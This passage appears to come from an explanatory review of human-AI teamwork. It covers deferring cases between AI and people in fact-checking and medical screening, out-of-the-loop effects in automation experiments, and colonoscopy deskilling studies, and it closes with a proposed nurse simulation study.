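The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues goes further than simulations of deferral because the researchers estimated the best division of work and then had people work under it. They based the division on V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI's probability x that the statement is true.

Suppose the AI's probabilities are calibrated, so that statements it rates at 70% are true 70% of the time. If it rates a statement at x, it will be right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". It should therefore decide alone when the larger of x and 1 − x exceeds V(x), and pass the statement on otherwise.

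In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with GPT-4o's probability on the screen and permission to search the web. Three points on the estimated curve show the pattern:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Person right, V(x) | AI alone right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

The two accuracy curves cross at about 33% and 69%, so the best policy is to pass statements between those values to people and automate the rest. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%.

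Economists call V(x) a sufficient statistic because it captures the combined effect of people's knowledge, biases and effort, so a designer who knows V(x) can choose a policy without modeling each of them separately. This assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see. For example, people shown "70%" must be equally accurate whether the AI's estimate is exactly 70% or the figure is an average of cases at 50% and 90%.

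In September 2024, new participants tested five policies, judging eight statements under each.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
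| People decide everything with one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right on 73.3% of statements. Dividing the cases and showing the probability beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and human review of everything by 2.6 points. Both differences are statistically significant. The division also cut average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

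Almost all of the gain came from choosing who decides. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). This is not surprising, because an uncertain prediction contains little information. The result also fits the radiologist study's conclusion that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

In the projection for GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned earlier, the share of statements passed to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people reviewed every statement, accuracy would fall from 86.4% to 83.0%. As models improve, choosing which cases to withhold from people may therefore matter more than choosing which to give them.

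### Screening and diagnosis

Deferral suits screening because most patients are healthy, so doctors spend much of their time on images with nothing to find. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to use an AI's opinion and when to rely on clinicians. Compared with British breast screening, in which two readers assess each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. It also did better than clinicians alone or AI alone in tuberculosis screening.

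Google DeepMind (2023) described this as a "hypothetical medical setting". Like most results on learned deferral, this one shows what would happen in a hospital if clinicians read the cases passed to them as they had read them before, but not whether they would read them that way.

Studies of other tasks had similar results. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, an AI gave confident answers on pneumonia for over half of the test cases. A group of radiologists decided the rest together, and the combination was more accurate than the radiologists or the AI alone. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a system for grading liver scarring reduced the need for a radiologist by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at recognising early scarring,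 and differences like this make deferral worthwhile.

A more cautious design replaces only one of two human readers with an AI. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* paired an AI with a human reader for photographs of the back of the eye and sent disagreements to arbitration. Compared with two human readers, this pairing greatly reduced human reading and performed about as well in some of the settings tested. It saves less work than full deferral, but a person can still overrule the AI when its confidence is high.

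### Where the comparison with adaptive automation breaks down

Deferral and adaptive automation both share work between people and the system and keep people involved. But deferral changes people's work in ways that moving control back and forth does not, so it may not have the same benefits.

**People see only the hard cases.** A steady run of unclear cases may tire people or lower their accuracy, and a drop in accuracy can erase the benefit of deferral. In the skin-lesion example, the threshold split passes 40 cases to the dermatologist, who gets 30 right. If the dermatologist got only 26 right, the split would do no better than the program alone.

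The fact-checking experiment is somewhat reassuring, because participants who received only uncertain statements did almost exactly as well as predicted from people who had seen every kind. Cases that are hard for an AI are also not necessarily hard for people. Without AI help, participants were only 1.6 points less accurate on statements where the AI's estimate was no more informative than the overall share of true statements than they were on average. But participants judged only eight statements, much less than a day's work, and learned the right answer after each one, which few professionals do. A radiologist and an AI also read the same image, so they may find the same cases hard more often than the participants and GPT-4o did.

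When a system clears healthy people on its own, disease is more common among the cases it passes on. Suppose that six of 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and an AI correctly clears 600 healthy ones. The share with cancer among the remaining 400 rises from 0.6% to 1.5%. The people reading these cases may recall too few women if they don't know about this rise, or too many if they think every case passed on is suspicious.

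A designer can tell people the new rate. When Agarwal and colleagues withheld the AI's individual probabilities, they told participants that 57% of the statements passed to them were true, compared with 65% of all statements. The policy again performed as predicted. Responding is harder when the incoming cases themselves change, as they did between Wikipedia and Reddit. Regular recalibration can correct for slow changes, but only if someone keeps collecting correct answers for new cases, including those the program decides alone.

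**No one catches the program's confident mistakes.** An operator under adaptive automation can usually still watch the machine and intervene, but under deferral nobody looks at the cases the program keeps, so its mistakes there go uncorrected. These mistakes don't formally count as overreliance, because no person accepted wrong advice, but the decisions are still wrong.

Even the most accurate policy can still produce many such mistakes. By a rough calculation from the published averages, GPT-4o was wrong on about 15% of the statements it decided alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 10%. Some of Sol's apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. The researchers checked 20 of them, and 12 were due to a wrong or ambiguous label.

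The main reply, as noted earlier, is that when an AI is accurate, people can overrule more of its right answers than its wrong ones. Suppose the dermatologist in the example would have caught two of the program's three confident mistakes. The dermatologist would still have made five mistakes on the other 57 photographs, for a total of six, so leaving all 60 to the program saves three mistakes.

This reply is weaker if some mistakes are much worse than others. If the two mistakes the dermatologist would have caught were missed melanomas, and the five others were needless removals, the program's decisions are worse, at 18 against 5, under the earlier weighting of nine to one. The designer should then use a stricter threshold for calling a lesion harmless than for calling it suspicious. Madras and colleagues use two thresholds, one for each answer, and the program defers to a person on every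 case in between.

A random audit can also detect when a program's confidence stops being reliable. Suppose a hospital sends a random 500 of 10,000 confident cases to doctors who don't see the program's answer. The doctors would find about 25 mistakes if the program's error rate were 5% and about 50 if it were 10%, a difference too large to put down to chance. The audit would miss most of the program's mistakes because it covers so few cases, but a jump in the error rate would give the hospital reason to raise the confidence threshold or stop automating.

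**People lose practice on easy cases.** Someone who sees only unclear lesions may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like, and a trainee may never acquire it. Adaptive automation, by contrast, returns the whole task to people from time to time. An audit sample would give them some ordinary cases, but the 5% sample that is enough to measure a program's error rate may be far too small to maintain a skill.

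## Why might short classification experiments miss out-of-the-loop effects?

Short classification experiments can show how often people follow wrong advice, but they reveal little about what happens to people who have stopped doing a task themselves. Half an hour is too short to see a dermatologist's skills decline from lack of practice. If the experiment uses unrelated photographs, participants also have no patient whose condition they could lose track of.

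### What people lose when they only monitor

The out-of-the-loop problem covers several losses, which researchers measure in different ways:

| Loss | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | A nurse doesn't know that a patient's blood pressure has been falling for ten minutes | Pause the simulation and ask about its current state |
| Fast detection of a failure | The monitoring software has stopped, and the nurse notices late | Time from the failure to the person's correct response |
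| Skill | The nurse has forgotten how to manage the patient without the software | Unaided work before and after a period with the software |

One loss can occur without the others. The nurse may know exactly how to treat falling blood pressure and still notice it too late.

In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, people took longer to make planning decisions after losing their automated aid. The slowdown was greatest for a group whose aid resembled the most automated life-support aid, which carried out its plan once the operator agreed.

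### Two kinds of task

A typical AI-advice experiment gives people far fewer chances to fall out of the loop. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues had people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from a list of five, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They also list seven earlier studies that found overreliance, in which participants did 20 to 50 tasks. The table compares the biography task with the first life-support experiment.

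| | Life-support simulation | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Between decisions | The system keeps running | Nothing happens |
| Pace | Oxygen can drift out of range while the person thinks | The person takes as long as they like |
| Other work | Recording carbon dioxide and clicking on an icon | None |
| Evidence | Each reading appears for 10 seconds after a click | The whole biography is on the screen |
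| Wrong advice | 1 of 19 diagnoses | 10 of 50 predictions |
| Total time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | About 23 minutes |

A series of unrelated cases, however long, can't measure lost awareness of a changing situation. Someone who stops concentrating during one biography is at no disadvantage on the next, which is about a different person. In the life-support task, by contrast, an operator who stops watching the oxygen level has to work out what has been happening before they can deal with it.

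The biography experiment also can't measure how slowly people take over when the AI fails. If the AI stopped halfway through, people would read the next biography without help. They might take longer, but nothing would get worse while they read.

Frequent errors also make a surprising first failure unlikely, because the first error usually comes early. If 10 of 50 predictions are wrong and the order is random, the chance of at least one error is 69% in the first five predictions and 92% in the first ten. The life-support aids got the first 18 cases right. An AI that is right 80% of the time on each case has less than a 2% chance of doing that.

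| Effect | Can a short series of cases show it? |
|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | Yes |
| Growing reliance | Yes, within the session |
| Surprise at the first failure | Only on the first error, and only after enough correct advice |
| Lost awareness | No |
| Slow takeover | No |
| Lost skill | Only with an unaided test afterwards, and only for loss that occurs within the session |

The meal experiments used an unaided test of this kind to measure learning. People can learn within an hour that avocados are high in fat, but an expert probably won't forget how to read a scan in that time.

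### The first failure

In their second life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of a first failure on 88 engineering students who used the aid that carried out repairs itself. The aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row. Half of the students had also seen it fail at the start. The researchers told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

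| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students who had already seen a failure were less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. The paper reports a p-value below 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.05. The evidence is therefore weaker than the percentages might suggest, although an earlier experiment with a similar task found the same pattern.

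A longer run of correct advice did not make people more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had expected it to. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, the error was less common after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The early failure had a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. Students' trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they kept checking 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. A questionnaire about trust would not have detected this difference in checking.

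This experiment also measured awareness directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student had to report what they had checked and what the readings showed. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not checked everything. Another 4 had opened every necessary reading but couldn't report the readings correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much too low. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

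Averaging over many errors can hide a first-failure effect. Suppose that an AI makes ten errors, and that people follow the first one 20% of the time and each later one 5% of the time. The average is

(20% + 9 × 5%) / 10 = 6.5%,

less than a third of the rate for the first error. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the first error separately, but each participant then provides just one observation.

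The calculation assumes that people find out about the first error. In the life-support task they did, because a wrong repair order left the warning light red. In a classification experiment without feedback, someone who accepts a wrong label may never learn that it was wrong, so they may treat the tenth error much like the first.

### When the situation keeps changing

A slow takeover is easier to see in tasks that keep going whether or not the operator responds. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three 30-minute sessions. They had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them off on the way out, and keep them from coming too close to each other.

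Half of the students had an aid that highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and they had to decide which pairs were in danger. The other half had a system that found the dangerous pairs and automatically moved one aircraft in each pair to a new altitude. Both systems missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts (d = 0.46), as the lumberjack claim predicts, but they did not resolve significantly fewer. An experiment that let people take their time and scored only accuracy would have found no effect of the degree of automation.

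The system failed on one conflict in five, as often as the AI does in many advice experiments. So people can be slow to take over even from a system that often fails, if the situation keeps changing. Rarer failures might have made the delay longer, but the experiment didn't test this.

The reason for the delay is less clear, and Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. Students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they felt busier or more tired than usual. For each extra point of workload on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving it fell by a factor of about 1.75. This seems at odds with the common explanation that people stop paying attention because higher automation leaves them with too little to do.

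The experiment also provides little evidence about AI that recommends an action. It compared a system that highlighted evidence with one that acted alone, and recommending an action falls between the two. The main sessions had no unaided group, so the results can't show whether either system left people slower than they would have been without it.

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to working with AI advice. Online participants steered a ship on a screen with six other ships, one of which was hostile and either hunted or shadowed them. They had to identify the hostile ship and its behaviour from how it responded to their moves. They had to remember earlier positions, which disappeared from the screen, but they set their own pace and no trial depended on earlier ones.

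The 126 participants did 8 trials alone, 16 with an aid and 2 more alone. After five moves, the aid highlighted the ship that seemed most likely to be hostile. It used a simple counting rule, not machine learning, and was right 87% of the time. Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points to 75% with the aid. Participants followed the aid on 71% of the trials where it was wrong.

In the last two trials, people did significantly worse than at the start (p = 0.01). Patton and colleagues had hoped that the aid would free people to learn the task, but it seems to have had the opposite effect. No group did all 26 trials without the aid, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the decline, although accuracy held steady within the earlier blocks.

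A change of habit could also explain the fall. People averaged about 16 moves per trial with the aid and 20 without it, but only about 17 in the last two trials, which were unaided. Those who made more moves were generally more accurate, so people may have kept the aided habit of stopping early rather than become worse at recognising hostile ships. That habit might disappear after a few more unaided trials, but the experiment ended too soon to tell.

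Half of the participants had also seen the aid's reason, such as how many times a ship had shadowed them. They got 50% right in the last two trials, compared with 39% for the others. The difference was not significant (p = 0.11), so the experiment doesn't establish whether explanations protect people's skill.

### Reliance over repeated sessions

Short experiments might miss out-of-the-loop effects, but Zhang and Tong suspected that long, tedious ones exaggerate overreliance because they make people careless. In their biography experiment, they gave some participants all 50 biographies at once and others ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. After excluding dropouts and invalid answers, they had 47 participants.

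Each block of five biographies contained one wrong AI prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. In their model, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in three of the four groups, or about 13 points over the whole series. People also came to agree with the AI more often and spend less time on each biography.

Zhang and Reicherts write in their later review that overreliance increased even when people used the AI in short sessions spread over a longer period. In the original study, however, overreliance in the short-session groups rose only among people who saw explanations, and it fell slightly among those who didn't. The study had too few participants for either trend to be reliable. Some participants also complained about the number of sessions, so splitting up the work may not have made it less tedious.

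If reliance grows with use, a short experiment captures only the start of that growth. But the experiment with biographies can't show whether participants came to trust the AI more or got bored, and boredom in that task may not predict how people rely on AI in their paid work.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Evidence on months of AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious growths on the live video. The task is continuous because the doctor has to keep searching while the picture moves.

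*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in colonoscopies without AI after their centres had started using it. A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors over 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

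| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish study compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, covering 1,443 procedures. It had no control group, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall in adenoma detection. For example, HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times higher in patients aged 60 or over. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they hadn't recorded.

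The study's confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, almost the same as if all the procedures were treated as independent. But the same 19 doctors did all the procedures, and if a few of them changed much more than the rest, the real uncertainty is larger.

The Norwegian results are reassuring but don't rule out a decline in detection. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI use were 0.93 times their earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. From a starting rate of 28.3%, the lower end of that interval would mean a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

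Ordinary practice could have hidden a loss among the less experienced doctors. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first on average, and they might have improved more without the AI. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase. Like the Polish study, this one had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

Other colonoscopy studies suggest that using AI may help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors who had trained with or without AI and found that those who had trained with it later performed better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's result as reassuring. The same program could affect trainees and experienced doctors differently, because trainees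 may learn from seeing what the AI marks, while experienced doctors have less to learn and already have skills they could lose.

Even a real fall in adenoma detection in Poland might not mean that doctors had lost skill. They may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully because they were used to a program that pointed out growths. Researchers could distinguish lost skill from less careful searching by showing the doctors recorded video and asking them to judge growths that someone else had already marked. Doctors who had only become less careful would do as well on this test as before.

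### Do more accurate models bring back the classic problem?

More accurate models make errors rare, as they were in the classic experiments. If an AI is right 99% of the time, about 61% of people will see no error in their first 50 cases. These people will meet their first failure after a long run of good advice, perhaps when they no longer expect one. The second life-support experiment suggests they are easier to mislead than people who have already seen the system fail. If so, an experiment with ten errors in 50 cases represents weak models and underestimates how often people will follow a strong model's rare mistakes.

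People also have more reason to leave the work to a strong model, so they get less practice. That lack of practice hurts their performance when the model is unavailable, and greater accuracy doesn't make outages less likely.

But even when errors are rare, each photograph in a series is a separate case, so there is no changing situation to lose track of. A radiologist who has accepted 500 correct diagnoses can still assess the next scan from scratch, because all the evidence is available. The air-traffic students were slow to take over from a system that failed often, and the life-support students were no easier to mislead after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. Both results suggest that a long run of successes is not the main cause of the classic effects, although 20 diagnoses in two hours is much less experience than a year of use.

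Rarer errors can also do less total harm, even if people catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a 90% accurate AI makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and people follow 40% of them, or 4. A 99% accurate AI makes only 1 mistake, so even if people always follow it, they make a quarter as many errors.

Slow takeovers and lost awareness depend more on whether the AI works on something that keeps changing, such as a ward of patients, than on how often it is right. Better accuracy probably makes the first failure more surprising and gives people less practice, but it doesn't cause slow takeovers or lost awareness by itself.

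### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether the short format hides the trade-off, researchers would have to give people the same problem in both formats. Nurses could look after simulated patients, with a model trained to predict which ones will get worse. In the live version, several patients' conditions would change at once while the nurses did other work. In the case version, nurses would see separate snapshots of the same patients at their own pace. Within each version, one group would have no AI, another would see the model's evidence, and a third would also see its recommendation.

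The experiment would run over several weeks, as follows:

1. Every nurse works without AI, to set a baseline.
2. The aided groups use a model that gives at least 50 correct predictions in a row, while the unaided groups practise for the same time.
3. The model makes one mistake, and the researchers record who follows it.
4. After more correct predictions, the model stops without warning. In the live version, the researchers time how long each nurse takes to respond to the next patient who gets worse.
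5. Every nurse works without AI again, straight away and a month later.

In the live version, the researchers would also pause the simulation now and then and ask which patients were getting worse.

If the case format hides the trade-off, nurses with recommendations should follow the mistake more often than nurses with evidence in the live version, but not in the case version. If the gap is the same in both versions, short experiments are good enough for studying wrong advice. If neither version shows a gap, and nurses with recommendations take over as quickly and keep as much skill as the others, the lumberjack claim fails for this task even under conditions that favour it.

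Because the aid makes only a single mistake, the experiment needs many nurses. Detecting a rise in how often people follow that mistake from 43% to 63%, as with the life-support aids, would take about 95 people per group. Showing that a gap of that size exists in one format and not in the other would take about twice as many per group, or 760 nurses in the four aided groups alone. Detecting a delay in takeover time as large as the one in the air-traffic experiment would take only about 75 nurses per group.
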